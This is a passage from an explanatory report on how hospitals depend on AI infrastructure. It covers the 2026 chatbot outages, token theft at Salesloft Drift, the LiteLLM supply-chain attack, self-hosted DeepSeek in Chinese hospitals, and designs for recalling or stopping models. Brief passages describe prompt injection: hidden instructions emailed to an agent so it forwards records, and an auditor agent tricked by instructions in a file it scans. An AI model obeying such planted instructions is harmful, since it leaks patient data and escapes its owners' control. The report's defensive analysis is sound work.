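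Claude and Grok are the pair most likely to have shared a cause. *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (Bell, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" as well as to Grok's users. Anthropic is one of those partners. *Colossus 1* (Epoch AI, 2026) records that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all the computing capacity of a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis. Claude's problems also began 22 minutes before users started reporting problems with Grok, a gap consistent with a single fault that people noticed at different speeds.

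If Anthropic uses all of Colossus 1, however, Grok must run somewhere else, so a fault inside Colossus 1 would not have stopped both Claude and Grok. A shared fault would have to be in something that serves more than one of SpaceXAI's sites, such as a power supply or a network. Neither company has said which site failed or whether Anthropic was among the affected partners, so a shared cause is probable but unconfirmed.

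ChatGPT seems to have failed separately. Its problems started 80 minutes after Claude's, and OpenAI blamed a routing error, meaning that traffic went to the wrong place, not that there was too much of it. Users switching from Claude could have contributed if OpenAI had been rerouting traffic to handle them, but nothing OpenAI has said suggests this.

Gemini's trouble, if it was real, is much more consistent with users switching services. It began two minutes after ChatGPT's and ended two minutes before OpenAI's fix, which fits many ChatGPT users trying Gemini and then going back. The timing also fits some people wrongly blaming Gemini while other services were down. Nobody has published traffic figures that would settle which explanation is right.

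### Was it coincidence?

The overlap would be surprising if the outages were independent. OpenAI reported on three ChatGPT outages in July 2026, averaging about three hours each. If ChatGPT, Claude and Grok each had three such outages a month, at random and independently, each service would have λ = 36 outages a year, each lasting D = 3/8,760 of a year. By this rough calculation, all three would be down together about 3λ³D² times a year, or roughly once in 60 years.

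If Claude and Grok failed from one cause, the only coincidence is that a separate ChatGPT outage overlapped with theirs. The chance of that is about 36 × 6/8,760, or one in 40, which is unlikely on any particular morning but would happen sooner or later. Outages probably cluster during American working hours, when companies make most of their changes and have the most traffic, and that would make an overlap more likely than one in 40.

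Under the same assumptions, Claude and Grok outages would overlap by chance a little less than once a year, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the two outages shared a cause. The apology to compute partners and the Memphis contract are stronger evidence.

### A second provider as backup

The usual advice to an organisation that depends on one AI provider is to sign up with a second. On the figures above, each provider would be down for about 108 hours a year. If they failed independently, they would almost never be down together. But if a tenth of each one's downtime came from something they shared, such as a data centre or a network like Cloudflare's, an organisation using both would have neither for about 12 hours a year, which is still nearly nine-tenths less than with one provider. A second provider is therefore worth having even if it is not fully independent, but most of the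 remaining downtime would come from what the two share.

These figures are almost certainly too pessimistic. July may have been a bad month for OpenAI, and most of its outages affected only some users, so the proportions matter more than the hours.

It is hard for a hospital to find out what infrastructure two providers share. A hospital could not have learned from its contract with Anthropic that Claude would run partly in a competitor's data centre. These arrangements can also change quickly. A hospital that investigated in April 2026 would have missed the Memphis agreement, which Anthropic signed in May. Hospitals could ask their providers to report changes in their main hosting or network suppliers, but a single hospital has little power to insist. The UK's financial regulators can now demand this sort of information from the critical suppliers they oversee.

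A backup provider can also run out of capacity when many customers switch to it at once. Suppose a large provider has four times the traffic of a smaller one. If the large provider fails and a tenth of its users switch to the smaller one, the smaller provider's traffic rises by 40% within minutes. It might refuse some requests or slow them all down, and the hospital would be competing with everyone else who had the same backup plan. Paying for guaranteed capacity would avoid this, but it is expensive for an emergency that is rare and may never happen.

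The hospital also has to set up the second provider beforehand. Staff cannot just paste a patient's record into another chatbot, because in the United States a company that handles patient data for a hospital needs an agreement under HIPAA, the health privacy law. The hospital has to test its prompts on the second model too, since instructions that work well on one model may produce a worse letter on another. If it uses a program to switch between the two automatically, that program becomes another control plane, and if the program fails, the hospital cannot use either model.

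Even so, a hospital that can borrow has little financial reason to keep a second claims clearinghouse, while a second AI model is often cheaper to keep ready. AI companies generally charge for use, so a standby model costs little beyond setup. If 200 doctors are on duty at any time and each loses five minutes an hour when the AI cannot draft letters, cutting annual downtime from 108 hours to 12 saves 1,600 hours of their time. The real saving might be a tenth of that and still justify a second contract for a large hospital. A small hospital with ten doctors on duty is probably better off having them type the letters during outages.

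### How much hospitals rely on AI from vendors

American hospitals get most of their AI from outside companies. In a 2023 survey, published by Paige Nong and colleagues in *Health Affairs* in 2025, 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, for example to estimate which patients were likely to deteriorate. Of those hospitals, 79% used models from the company that made their health record software. The US government's health IT office reported that 71% of hospitals used such tools within their records system in 2024, up from 66% in 2023.

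These figures don't measure dependence on ChatGPT or Claude, because a model that predicts patient deterioration may run inside the health record system and keep working when every chatbot is down. The surveys also predate much of the spread of hosted language models that draft notes and letters, so they probably understate how much hospitals now depend on hosted AI. Among the hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had checked them for accuracy on their own patients. The other 39% would have had trouble noticing if a vendor's update had made a model worse.

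The reports that OpenAI published in December 2024 and Cloudflare in November 2025 do not mention hospitals, so they do not show what clinicians did during the outages. The Nuance outage of 2017 is a better guide for drafting and dictation. Doctors typed their notes or used another product, and the work took longer but continued. Those doctors had all learned to write notes without help, which may be less true of people who train with an AI that writes the first draft.

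There is some evidence that clinicians who get used to AI do worse without it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

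The study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed, and it covered planned procedures, not a sudden failure. But if the effect is real, it is more worrying than slow paperwork, because nothing alerts a doctor who misses a growth. It would also mean that a hospital cannot assume its staff will perform as well without the AI as they did before it arrived. A hospital could test this, as Cloudflare tests its emergency access, by switching off a drafting tool for a planned afternoon and comparing the letters with those from an ordinary day.

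## Salesloft Drift, 2025: an AI chat service that held its customers' keys

When an AI service has permission to work inside its customers' other systems, a break-in can do more harm than an outage, because the intruder can use that permission too. Salesloft, an Atlanta company that sells software for sales teams, owns Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. In August 2025, intruders used Drift's stored permissions to copy data from several hundred organisations without breaking into those organisations' own networks.

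### How an access token works

A sales chat agent is more useful if it can check whether a visitor is already a customer and record the conversation. Many companies keep that information in Salesforce, an online database of customers and sales. To connect Drift, an administrator signed in to Salesforce once and approved the link. Salesforce then issued Drift a token, a long string of characters that stands for the approval. Drift sent the token with each request, and Salesforce accepted it without requiring a password or login code.

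OAuth, the standard for this, normally uses two tokens. An access token gives access to the data and usually expires within hours. A refresh token lasts much longer and lets the service get new access tokens, so the connection can run for months without anyone signing in again. This is safer than giving Drift a password, since the customer can cancel the token without changing anything else. But anyone who steals a refresh token can usually use it from their own computer. A second login factor would probably have stopped the intruders at Change Healthcare, but it does not help here because the administrator has already passed that check.

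### Ten days of copying

Salesloft said that intruders had access to its account on GitHub, where programmers store code, for several months up to June 2025. According to CyberScoop, they then entered Drift's systems in Amazon's cloud and took the tokens for customers' connections. Salesloft did not explain how the intruders got into the GitHub account.

Google's security researchers date the theft from 8 August to at least 18 August (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). The intruders counted the records in a customer's database and then exported them, including up to 10,000 support cases in one query. Some of their requests carried the label "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher", which suggests a tool built to work through many customers in turn. They then searched the copies for passwords and keys to cloud services. They deleted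 their query jobs to hide their activity, but Salesforce's logs survived.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) pointed out that the theft was hard to spot because the requests came from an application the customers had already approved. Similarly, the commands that wiped Stryker's laptops came from a genuine administrator's account.

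### What the customers lost

The website *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise* lists 31 companies that disclosed they were affected. Most lost business contact details and some text from support cases, and most said their own products were unaffected. At least a dozen sell security products or services, so the compromise also affected careful buyers of software, although security companies may be more willing than others to disclose an incident.

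The damage spread mainly through support cases, because customers sometimes paste passwords into them. Integrity360 quotes Cloudflare as warning its customers that anything they had shared through its support system, including passwords, "should be considered compromised". Some of those customers had presumably never used Drift.

How much a company lost depended on what it kept in Salesforce. Dynatrace, which makes monitoring software, did not use Salesforce for support cases and lost only contact names and company identifiers. HackerOne, which collects reports of security flaws from researchers, said it stored those reports separately and the intruders did not reach them.

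None of the 31 is a hospital or other health provider, but this is weak evidence that health organisations were unaffected, because the list covers less than a twentieth of the 700. A hospital that lost only the names of its business contacts would also have had little reason to announce it, since US health privacy law protects patients' information.

### Revoking everyone's tokens

Larsen and colleagues and Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) give the dates of the response.

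| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 August | Theft from Salesforce databases begins |
| 9 August | Intruders read email in a few Google accounts connected to Drift |
| 18 August | Last known theft |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 28 August | Salesforce blocks Drift, then every other Salesloft product; Google announces that it has revoked Drift's email tokens |
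| 7 September | Salesforce reconnects Salesloft's products, except Drift |

Salesforce had issued all the tokens, so it could cut off the intruders everywhere at once, without waiting for customers to act or sending technicians to them. But it revoked the tokens 12 days after the theft began and two days after the last known copying, so the intruders may already have had what they wanted. Revoking the tokens also did not disable the stolen passwords, which their owners had to change.

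According to Krebs on Security (2025), the 20 August notice asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention the token theft. Customers who did so gave Drift new tokens eight days before Salesforce decided to block the connection altogether. There is no public sign that the intruders used the new tokens, but it was risky to ask customers to reconnect before investigators knew how far the intruders had got.

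Each platform could revoke only the tokens it had issued. Salesloft at first indicated that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google's researchers confirmed that the intruders had also stolen tokens for Drift's email feature. Google revoked those tokens 19 days after the intruders had used them.

Some companies learned of the theft late. Toast, which sells software to restaurants, found out on 26 August about copying that had begun on 12 August, and the web-hosting company Pantheon found out on 28 August. Elastic, a search software company, received no notice but investigated. It found that the intruders might have been able to read one email account, which included messages containing passwords or keys that might still have worked.

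The block also stopped legitimate use. Companies that used Salesloft's other products lost their link to Salesforce for about ten days, until the security firm Mandiant had checked Salesloft's repairs. The Hacker News reported that Salesloft took Drift itself offline in September. Salesforce closed its notice in June 2026 without recording that Drift had been reconnected.

Ending a theft is worth losing a sales chatbot for a few weeks. The decision to revoke the tokens would be harder if the service were an AI agent that booked appointments or passed on test results for 200 hospitals. The records company would face the same choice as UnitedHealth did over disconnecting Change Healthcare, and should probably still revoke them. The hospitals would cope better if each had a list of the tasks that would stop and staff who knew how to do them by hand.

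### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is a software package that programs use to send requests to models from many AI companies. It can also run as a gateway that holds an organisation's keys for all of them, and its developers call this gateway "one control plane" for models, agents and tools. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two altered versions of the package that stole passwords and keys from any computer that installed them.

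The attackers got in through Trivy, a program that scans software for flaws. LiteLLM's automated build system always fetched the latest version of Trivy, so after attackers tampered with it, the altered version ran inside the build system and could read the credentials LiteLLM used to publish releases. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, blame three of their own choices: they did not pin Trivy to a specific version, they ran all the build steps in one shared environment, and they used long-lived publishing credentials.

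FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company found the malware. A plugin in an AI coding tool had fetched LiteLLM automatically on an engineer's computer. The malware ran whenever Python started, and it started Python itself, so copies multiplied until the machine crashed. Without this bug in the malware, the theft might have gone unnoticed for longer.

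Accounts differ on how long the altered versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate, because PyPI imposed the quarantine and received its first report only after 79 minutes. LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed the package up to 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload, to check their systems.

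Download counts can overstate the number of victims, because one automated system can download a package hundreds of times. PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the newest version. Those users were exposed, as were people whose other software fetched LiteLLM for them. Customers of LiteLLM's hosted service were not exposed, nor were those who ran its official packaged gateway, which used fixed versions of its components. In this case, the centrally prepared versions were safer than those developers assembled themselves.

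The security company CloudSEK later linked the attack to more than 2,500 organisations. CloudSEK said that it measured exposure and did not prove that every organisation on the list had lost anything, according to SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*. Two days after that article, Arghire (2026) reported that over 95% of the organisations had been exposed through Trivy before the altered LiteLLM versions existed, which leaves at most about 125 for LiteLLM. The list includes one drug company, Regeneron, but this does not show that LiteLLM exposed it or that it lost data. The link to LiteLLM is clearer for the AI recruiting firm Mercor, which was investigating an attack through LiteLLM when a criminal group claimed to have taken four terabytes of its data.

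PyPI could stop new downloads with one action, as Salesforce had stopped Drift, but nobody could cancel all the stolen secrets at once. Cloud companies, AI providers and the victims had issued them, so each victim had to work out which keys the malware could have read and replace them one by one. Kurmi (2026), in *Team PCP Stole 78,330 Secrets From 2,186 Organizations*, counted 157 organisations whose keys to OpenAI's models were stolen in the wider campaign. A thief can use such a key to run models at the owner's expense until the owner cancels it.

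### Why AI agents enlarge the risk

Drift was mainly used to chat with website visitors, and its tokens could give access to a company's customer database. An AI agent that does office work may need access to email, calendars, shared files and patient records. It may also work at night, when nobody is there to sign in for it, so its owner is likely to give it broad, long-lasting permissions. If one supplier runs such an agent for 200 hospitals and connects it to five systems in each, the supplier holds 1,000 tokens.

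A token thief can do only what the token allows, but an agent can also misuse its own token. An attacker might email the agent hidden instructions that make it forward records, without stealing the token. Revoking the token would stop this too, once somebody noticed, but the requests would be even harder to tell from ordinary work than a thief's because they would come from the real agent on its usual servers.

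Suppliers were still keeping large collections of tokens a year after Drift. In June 2026 intruders broke into Klue, whose software tracks its customers' competitors. They stole tokens for nine platforms, including Salesforce, Slack, Google Drive and Zoom, according to a *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms. The intruders had used an old testing credential that nobody had switched off, according to Hackread's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Hits Customer Data*. Salesforce disabled Klue's connection on 17 June, six days after the break-in.

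### Narrower, shorter-lived and separate permissions

The Drift theft offers some evidence for narrow permissions. The intruders could read only the Google accounts that someone had connected to Drift, and Google found very few such accounts. But in Salesforce, a single token could expose a whole company's customer list and support cases. A sales agent with no permission to read support cases could not have leaked the passwords in them.

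Narrow permissions are harder to set for an agent whose work requires sensitive data. A hospital's letter-writing agent has to read patient records, but it could be limited to current inpatients. Suppose the hospital has 500 inpatients, who stay five days on average, and a million patients on file. A thief who held the agent's token for ten days could then read about 1,500 records instead of a million. But someone would have to maintain the limit, and staff would complain whenever it blocked a letter for a patient who had just gone home.

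Short-lived tokens help if the thief copies them once and leaves. PyPI recommends short-lived credentials for publishing software because a thief can use a long-lived one long after the break-in. Short-lived tokens would have helped less against intruders who stayed inside Drift's systems and could copy each new token as it arrived. A short-lived publishing credential might not have protected LiteLLM either, if the altered Trivy had run in the same environment and used the credential immediately. Dholakia and Jaff therefore plan to separate the build steps as well.

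Giving each customer a separate token limits a theft only if the supplier also stores the tokens separately. Drift's customers already had separate tokens, so a company could disconnect Drift without affecting anyone else, but the intruders could take the tokens from one place. With ten stores for 20 hospitals each, an intruder who opened one store would get 100 of the 1,000 tokens. Dividing the tokens would not help if one administrator's account could open all ten stores.

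A platform can also reject tokens sent from unexpected addresses. Larsen and colleagues list many of the intruders' addresses as exits from Tor, a network that hides a user's location, which a sales chatbot has no obvious reason to use. If Salesforce had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own servers, those requests would have failed. The intruders could have tried again from inside Drift's cloud, but that would have taken more work and made them more likely to be noticed.

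A hospital can go further and require the supplier to get a short-lived token from the hospital's own sign-in system for each task. The hospital could then cut off one agent in seconds without waiting for the supplier or the records company, and would have its own log of every use. At Heritage Valley, which blamed Nuance's permanent connection for its infection, a link that opened only on request would at least have given the malware less time to cross. But the agent would stop working whenever the hospital's sign-in system was down.

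## AI that hospitals run themselves

A hospital that runs an AI model on its own server can keep its patients' records away from outside suppliers, and the model keeps working when a supplier fails. Chinese hospitals have probably tried this on the largest scale. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model free even for commercial use, and hospitals began installing it within weeks.

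### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, searched the websites and WeChat accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals for announcements of DeepSeek installations. The Third Affiliated Hospital of Sun Yat-sen University was the first to announce one, on 10 February 2025. By late June, 48 of the hospitals had a total of 58 installations, 37 of which dated from the first month.

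National counts vary. *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025) covers only the highest tier of hospital. The Star's *DeepSeek's AI in hospitals is 'too fast, too soon'* (2025) reports at least 300 hospitals by early March 2025, and The Wire China cites a count of more than 755 hospitals and clinics by May.

Doctors may not use a model that their hospital has installed. Liu, Xie and colleagues surveyed 571 medical staff at 102 institutions for *Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare* (2026). About 43% reported that their institution had installed DeepSeek, but 80% had never used it to write clinical documents. The survey recruited people through professional networks and online platforms, which probably attracted those already interested in AI, so use among all staff may be lower. Installation was about twice as common in eastern China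 as in the west.

Hospitals intended to use the model for clinical decisions as well as paperwork. Of the 58 installations that Jiang and colleagues found, 35 were meant to help with diagnosis, 29 with clinical documents, 28 with appointments and 23 with choosing treatments.

At least 37 of the 58 hospitals ran their AI privately, and the others did not disclose how they ran theirs. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek-Based Applications in Healthcare* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists three of the top 20 hospitals as using Huawei's Ascend processors. Many organisations buy an "all-in-one machine", a server with the model and its software already installed. *大模型一体机应用研究报告* (2025), a report by the Chinese government research institute CAICT, names Huawei and Cambricon among the chip suppliers. It also quotes a plan by the city of Shenzhen to promote such machines in medicine, finance and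 government.

A hospital that buys a machine to run its own AI owns the hardware but still needs the seller for repairs and new software. If the seller keeps a remote login to every machine it has sold, it has a control plane that reaches all its customers, even though each model runs on site.

### Too fast, too soon

In April 2025 a group that included Wong Tien Yin, the founding head of Tsinghua University's medical schools, warned in *JAMA* that hospitals were adopting DeepSeek too quickly. According to The Star, the group worried that the model could produce false but convincing answers that busy doctors might rely on. It also said that running the model on site makes each hospital responsible for security, which many lack the means to provide.

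Hospitals' published accounts of their own testing support the first worry. Jiang and colleagues found that hospitals mentioned assessing the model beforehand for only 21 of the 58 installations. They gave a result for 13 and did not explain how they had tested the model for any. Hospitals claimed 90% to 100% accuracy in diagnosis, while studies that compared DeepSeek with known answers found 62% to 89%.

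The two ranges are not directly comparable because the cases differed. The studies were also small, with a median of 21 cases, and none tested a model as a hospital had installed it. So some hospitals' systems may have been as good as the hospitals claimed, but outsiders have no way to check.

Chinese rules on generative AI mostly apply to the companies that provide the technology, so they cover the operator when the provider hosts the model. A hospital that downloads a model and runs it is itself the operator, and Jiang and colleagues found that the rules place few direct duties on hospitals in this position.

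### Hospitals as suppliers

By 2026 the largest hospitals had moved from installing models to building them. China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026) reports that West China Hospital in Chengdu used its own system to generate more than 1.1 million medical records in 2025. The hospital estimated that this saved over 300,000 hours, or about 16 minutes a record.

East Hospital in Shanghai developed a model called Med-Go, which 46 community health centres and more than 30 other large hospitals now use. This makes East Hospital a supplier. If it updates all the copies from Shanghai, more than 76 institutions share one control plane. If each institution updates its own copy, somebody has to make sure that every copy is updated.

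Small clinics mostly get AI as a service from outside providers. China Daily's *Digitized medical services scale up, but real-world performance remains uneven* (2026) quotes Wu You of Tsinghua University, who said in May that top hospitals usually try AI first and that direct adoption in primary care was still limited. Five months later, Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported that AI assistants were appearing in community health centres. Ant Group's service had reached more than 40 cities, tens of thousands of doctors and over 5 million residents.

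The Chinese government wants AI diagnostic tools throughout primary care by 2030, according to The Wire China. Few village clinics could run their own model, so meeting that target would probably centralise the country's medical AI further.

### What it costs

DeepSeek's full model has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The company also released smaller "distilled" versions trained to imitate it. Lv and colleagues estimate the yearly cost of running each size.

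| Parameters | Graphics processor | Estimated cost per year (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | One consumer card (RTX 3090) | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| 32 billion | One consumer card (RTX 4090) | 100,000 to 300,000 |
| 70 billion | One data-centre card (A100) | 400,000 to 1 million |
| 671 billion | Eight data-centre cards (A100) | At least 2 million |

The last figure is probably too low. The estimate allows 160 gigabytes of graphics memory for the full model, but the model takes up about 335 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits per parameter, so a hospital would have to buy more memory or accept slower answers. The estimates also date from early 2025, and two of the researchers work for a company that builds such systems with hospitals.

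Smaller hospitals mostly bought smaller models. Six of the top 20 hospitals disclosed the size of their model, and five of those ran the full model. Of ten hospitals further down the rankings, only two ran it. "DeepSeek" in a city hospital may therefore be quite a different product from "DeepSeek" in a county hospital, so testing one may reveal little about the other.

Lv and colleagues add that maintaining a fully local system can cost more than a million yuan a year, which would be several times the estimate for running the 32-billion-parameter version. A small hospital could therefore spend more on engineers than on the machine.

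Sharing one model is much cheaper than running many. If each of Shanghai's 46 community health centres ran its own 32-billion-parameter model, they would spend between 4.6 million and 13.8 million yuan a year in total. One shared copy of the full model would start at about 2 million yuan a year. Even if it needed twice the hardware to serve all the centres, it would cost less than the smaller models and give better answers.

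Part of the saving comes from using the equipment more. Zhang (2026) reports in *“硬啃”医疗AI硬骨头* that a hospital that builds its own digital pathology system typically spends millions of yuan and more than half a year, then uses less than half of its capacity. The report covers an event at which Huawei was promoting a cloud alternative, so the comparison favours Huawei's product. Low use is still plausible, because a hospital has to buy enough capacity for its busiest hour and most pathology work can wait.

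### What the hospital gains and takes on

The most obvious benefit is that a hospital can keep using AI when outside services fail. During the overlapping outages of 3 September 2026, a hospital with its own model could have continued drafting letters. The hospital's own server can also fail, and if it has only one, it may wait days for a part. But that outage affects only one hospital, so its neighbours can still help.

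Patients' data can also stay on site. *The advantage of DeepSeek in local deployment technology bridges the gap* (Chang, Xu and Wei, 2025), by three neurosurgeons at Peking Union Medical College Hospital, treats privacy as the first obstacle to using language models in hospitals. Removing names and other identifying details from records before sending them to an outside model is difficult, and a hospital that sends nothing out can skip this step.

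Nobody outside the hospital can change a model it has downloaded, so the hospital can test one version and keep using it for years. But the model's training data goes out of date. A model from January 2025 will not have been trained on a drug warning issued the following spring, so the hospital has to supply newer guidance with each question.

A hospital that runs its own AI takes over the work that a provider would otherwise do. *Expert consensus on the deployment of DeepSeek in medical institutions* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), written with specialists from nearly 30 Chinese institutions, gives guidance on assessing needs and legal risks, preparing data, choosing a model, training staff, monitoring performance and handling emergencies. Hospitals seem to have monitored their models unevenly. Jiang and colleagues note only one, Fudan University Children's Hospital, that had a framework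 for monitoring the model in clinical use, and it published no details.

The privacy of local data also depends on the server's network settings. Much of the software for running open-weight models accepts requests without a password unless an administrator adds one. This does little harm on a closed network, but if a technician opens the server to the internet so that doctors can use it from home, strangers can use it without a password too. They might only waste the hospital's computing time, but if the model can look up patient records, they might be able to get those as well.

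### Recalling a flawed model

If researchers discover that a hosted model gives dangerous dosing advice for children, its provider can withdraw it for everyone, as OpenAI did with its flattering GPT-4o update. If a DeepSeek model that hospitals had downloaded had the same fault, DeepSeek could publish a warning and a corrected version, but it could not withdraw the hospitals' copies.

It would also be hard to tell which hospitals needed the warning, because 32 of the 58 installations had no public mention of the version. Some hospitals have built specialised models on DeepSeek, such as a kidney dialysis model at Sun Yat-sen University's First Affiliated Hospital, and these could inherit the flaw under a different name.

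Without central control, some hospitals would keep running a faulty model for weeks after a recall. If 755 sites each took an average of 30 days to replace the model, and replaced it at random times, about 100 would still be running it after 60 days. These would probably include the hospitals with the fewest engineers, which are also the least able to spot bad advice by other means.

A health ministry could recall a model without remote access to hospitals' servers. It could keep a list of which version each hospital runs, including any model built on that version, and require each hospital to confirm that it had acted on a warning. This would be cheap and would spare officials from asking every hospital during an emergency, as they had to in the NHS in 2017. The hospital would still need another model to switch to, and the previous version would be suitable only if it did not have the same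 flaw.

### Nine agents and an auditor

When an organisation maintains its own software, the copies also tend to become slightly different over time. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes this at an American health technology company with nine AI agents. Each agent had its own virtual machine in Google's cloud and used Claude through Amazon's. Amazon hosted the model, but the company had to maintain the agents itself, much as a hospital would.

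The machines started from a standard setup that had no firewall and ran a printing service that accepted connections from any network. The company tightened the setup in February 2026 and again on 9 March. Two days later it audited all nine machines and found four serious problems on three of them. One agent's machine had 12 passwords and keys in a startup file, and any program on the machine could read another file that held all the agent's credentials. The machines were also running different versions of the same software.

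The other six machines were clean, and the company fixed all four serious problems that day. Four less serious ones were still unfixed when Maiti wrote. A thief who found those 12 keys could have used them much as the Drift intruders used stolen tokens.

But the auditor was itself an AI agent, called Tony, which could log in to all nine machines and change them. This gave nine agents on separate machines a shared control plane. An attacker who took over Tony would have controlled the whole fleet, whereas taking over any other agent would have given them one machine. Tony could also be tricked like any other agent, for instance by instructions hidden in a file it was checking.

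Maiti calls this the "audit agent paradox" and says the company limited Tony's account to managing the fleet and recorded its actions in a log that the agent could not alter. The log would help investigators afterwards, but it would not stop Tony from deleting files. Maiti suggests that future systems could use ordinary scanning programs instead of an agent, or give the scanning and the repairs to two separately authorised systems.

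Separating scanning from repair would help, but a read-only scanner that looks for exposed passwords is still dangerous because it can collect every one it finds. It would be safer for each machine to check itself and report only the result, such as "one file has the wrong permissions". An engineer could then log in to that machine and repair it.

The company planned a stronger design in which agents never hold keys. Each agent would send its requests through a small separate program that adds the key, and could connect only to addresses on an approved list. This would have limited a theft like the one at Drift. Maiti counts the design as handling nine of eleven known ways of attacking agents, but one of the nine is a case of agents helping each other, which needed no defence. The count is based on comparing the design with published attacks, not on testing it. The paper describes a "90 day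 deployment", but its dated stages cover only about five weeks, from 3 February to 9 March, so the evidence on hardening the fleet is thinner than that description suggests.

Hosting the model locally would not have protected the agents tested in a study at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. The Star reports that agents built on most mainstream models were open to attack, and that those using DeepSeek-R1 were the most vulnerable.

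### Who should be able to stop a model

There are good arguments for and against letting a vendor keep remote control of a model. When a US appeals court ruled against Anthropic in September 2026, the majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk, without requiring anyone to show that it had ever misused that ability. If a vendor can change a model, a hostile government, a dishonest employee or an intruder might do so through the vendor.

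A model that nobody can stop is also a risk. In October 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that companies should treat a powerful model like an insider who might make mistakes or be compromised. An authorised person should always be able to stop it, even mid-task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*.

These positions conflict only if the authorised person has to work for the vendor. A hospital that runs its own model can stop it by switching off the server, which satisfies Nadella and gives the vendor no power. But the hospital loses the vendor's knowledge of complaints from all its customers, and on its own might take months to notice a rare fault. It therefore makes sense for the vendor to send warnings and for the hospital to control the shutdown.

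Someone on duty at night needs to know where the off switch is and have the authority to use it without finding a manager first. Stopping an agent in the middle of a task can also cause harm. If it has cancelled a patient's old prescription but not yet entered the new one, the patient has neither. The hospital therefore needs a record, kept outside the agent, of which steps are finished, so that a pharmacist can complete the rest by hand.

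### Regional control and local operation

A middle course between the hundred separate hospitals and the single national service is for a regional team to prepare updates for perhaps 20 hospitals, while each hospital runs its own copy and decides when to accept a new version. Lv and colleagues recommend something close to this for mid-sized Chinese hospitals, with training in a shared data centre and the daily work done on site. They recommend that the largest hospitals run everything themselves and the smallest use the cloud.

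Some Chinese authorities are already building regional systems. The Xinjiang Health Commission's *自治区鼓励推动“人工智能+医疗卫生”建设应用发展实施方案*, a plan for 2026 to 2028, includes a health information platform for the whole region, a unified database, and centres that check prescriptions for a county's hospitals. Sharma and Shah describe a looser version for AI agents, in which local control domains share policies but keep their own authority.

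For the middle course to work, the hospital has to store everything the system needs on its own equipment, including the model, its instructions, the rules it must follow and the list of people who may use it. If the regional office loses its connection or its computers, the hospital keeps using the last settings it accepted. The model can safely run unchanged for months, but a nurse dismissed yesterday should not still have access next week. The list of users could therefore expire after two or three days, and an administrator on site could renew it by hand.

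Letting hospitals choose when to update also creates an unplanned staged rollout. If 20 hospitals install a new model at random times over a month, and a fault shows up within three days of the first installation, only two or three hospitals will have installed it. The delay usually does little harm, because the old model still works.

Hospitals should probably let the regional team install security patches and keep the right to choose for the model itself. If each unpatched flaw carries a one in 10,000 chance of an intrusion per day, the invented figure used earlier, then delaying ten patches a year by an average of 15 days would add 1.5 percentage points to a hospital's yearly chance of an intrusion. Across 20 hospitals, the chance that at least one suffers an extra intrusion would be about one in four. One possible division of responsibilities is below.

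| Change | Who prepares it | Who carries it out | How soon | If the link to the region is down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security patch | Regional team | Regional team, a few hospitals first | Within days | Hospital staff install it from a disc or drive |
| New model version | Regional team | The hospital, after its own tests | When ready | The hospital keeps the old version |
| Recall of a flawed model | The developer or a regulator | The hospital, which confirms that it has acted | Within a day | The region phones the hospital |
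| Emergency stop | The hospital, in advance | Staff on duty | At once | It works without the link |

This arrangement still has a control plane in the first row, though an intruder who took over the regional team's account could damage only 20 hospitals instead of 200. Requiring a second person to approve each batch would reduce the risk further. The arrangement does not protect against a flaw in the model if every region has chosen the same one.

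The region also has to limit how long hospitals can wait to update. Otherwise it will end up supporting a dozen versions at once, and the hospitals' systems will diverge as the nine agents did. Supporting only the current version and the one before it would be a reasonable rule.

Very small hospitals will find it hard to decide whether to accept a new version because they have nobody to test it. A region could pair each one with a larger neighbour and send it new versions two weeks after the neighbour accepts them. A prescription-checking centre like those in Xinjiang's plan also needs a fallback, such as a short list of dangerous drug combinations stored at each hospital, so that pharmacists can keep dispensing when the centre is unreachable.
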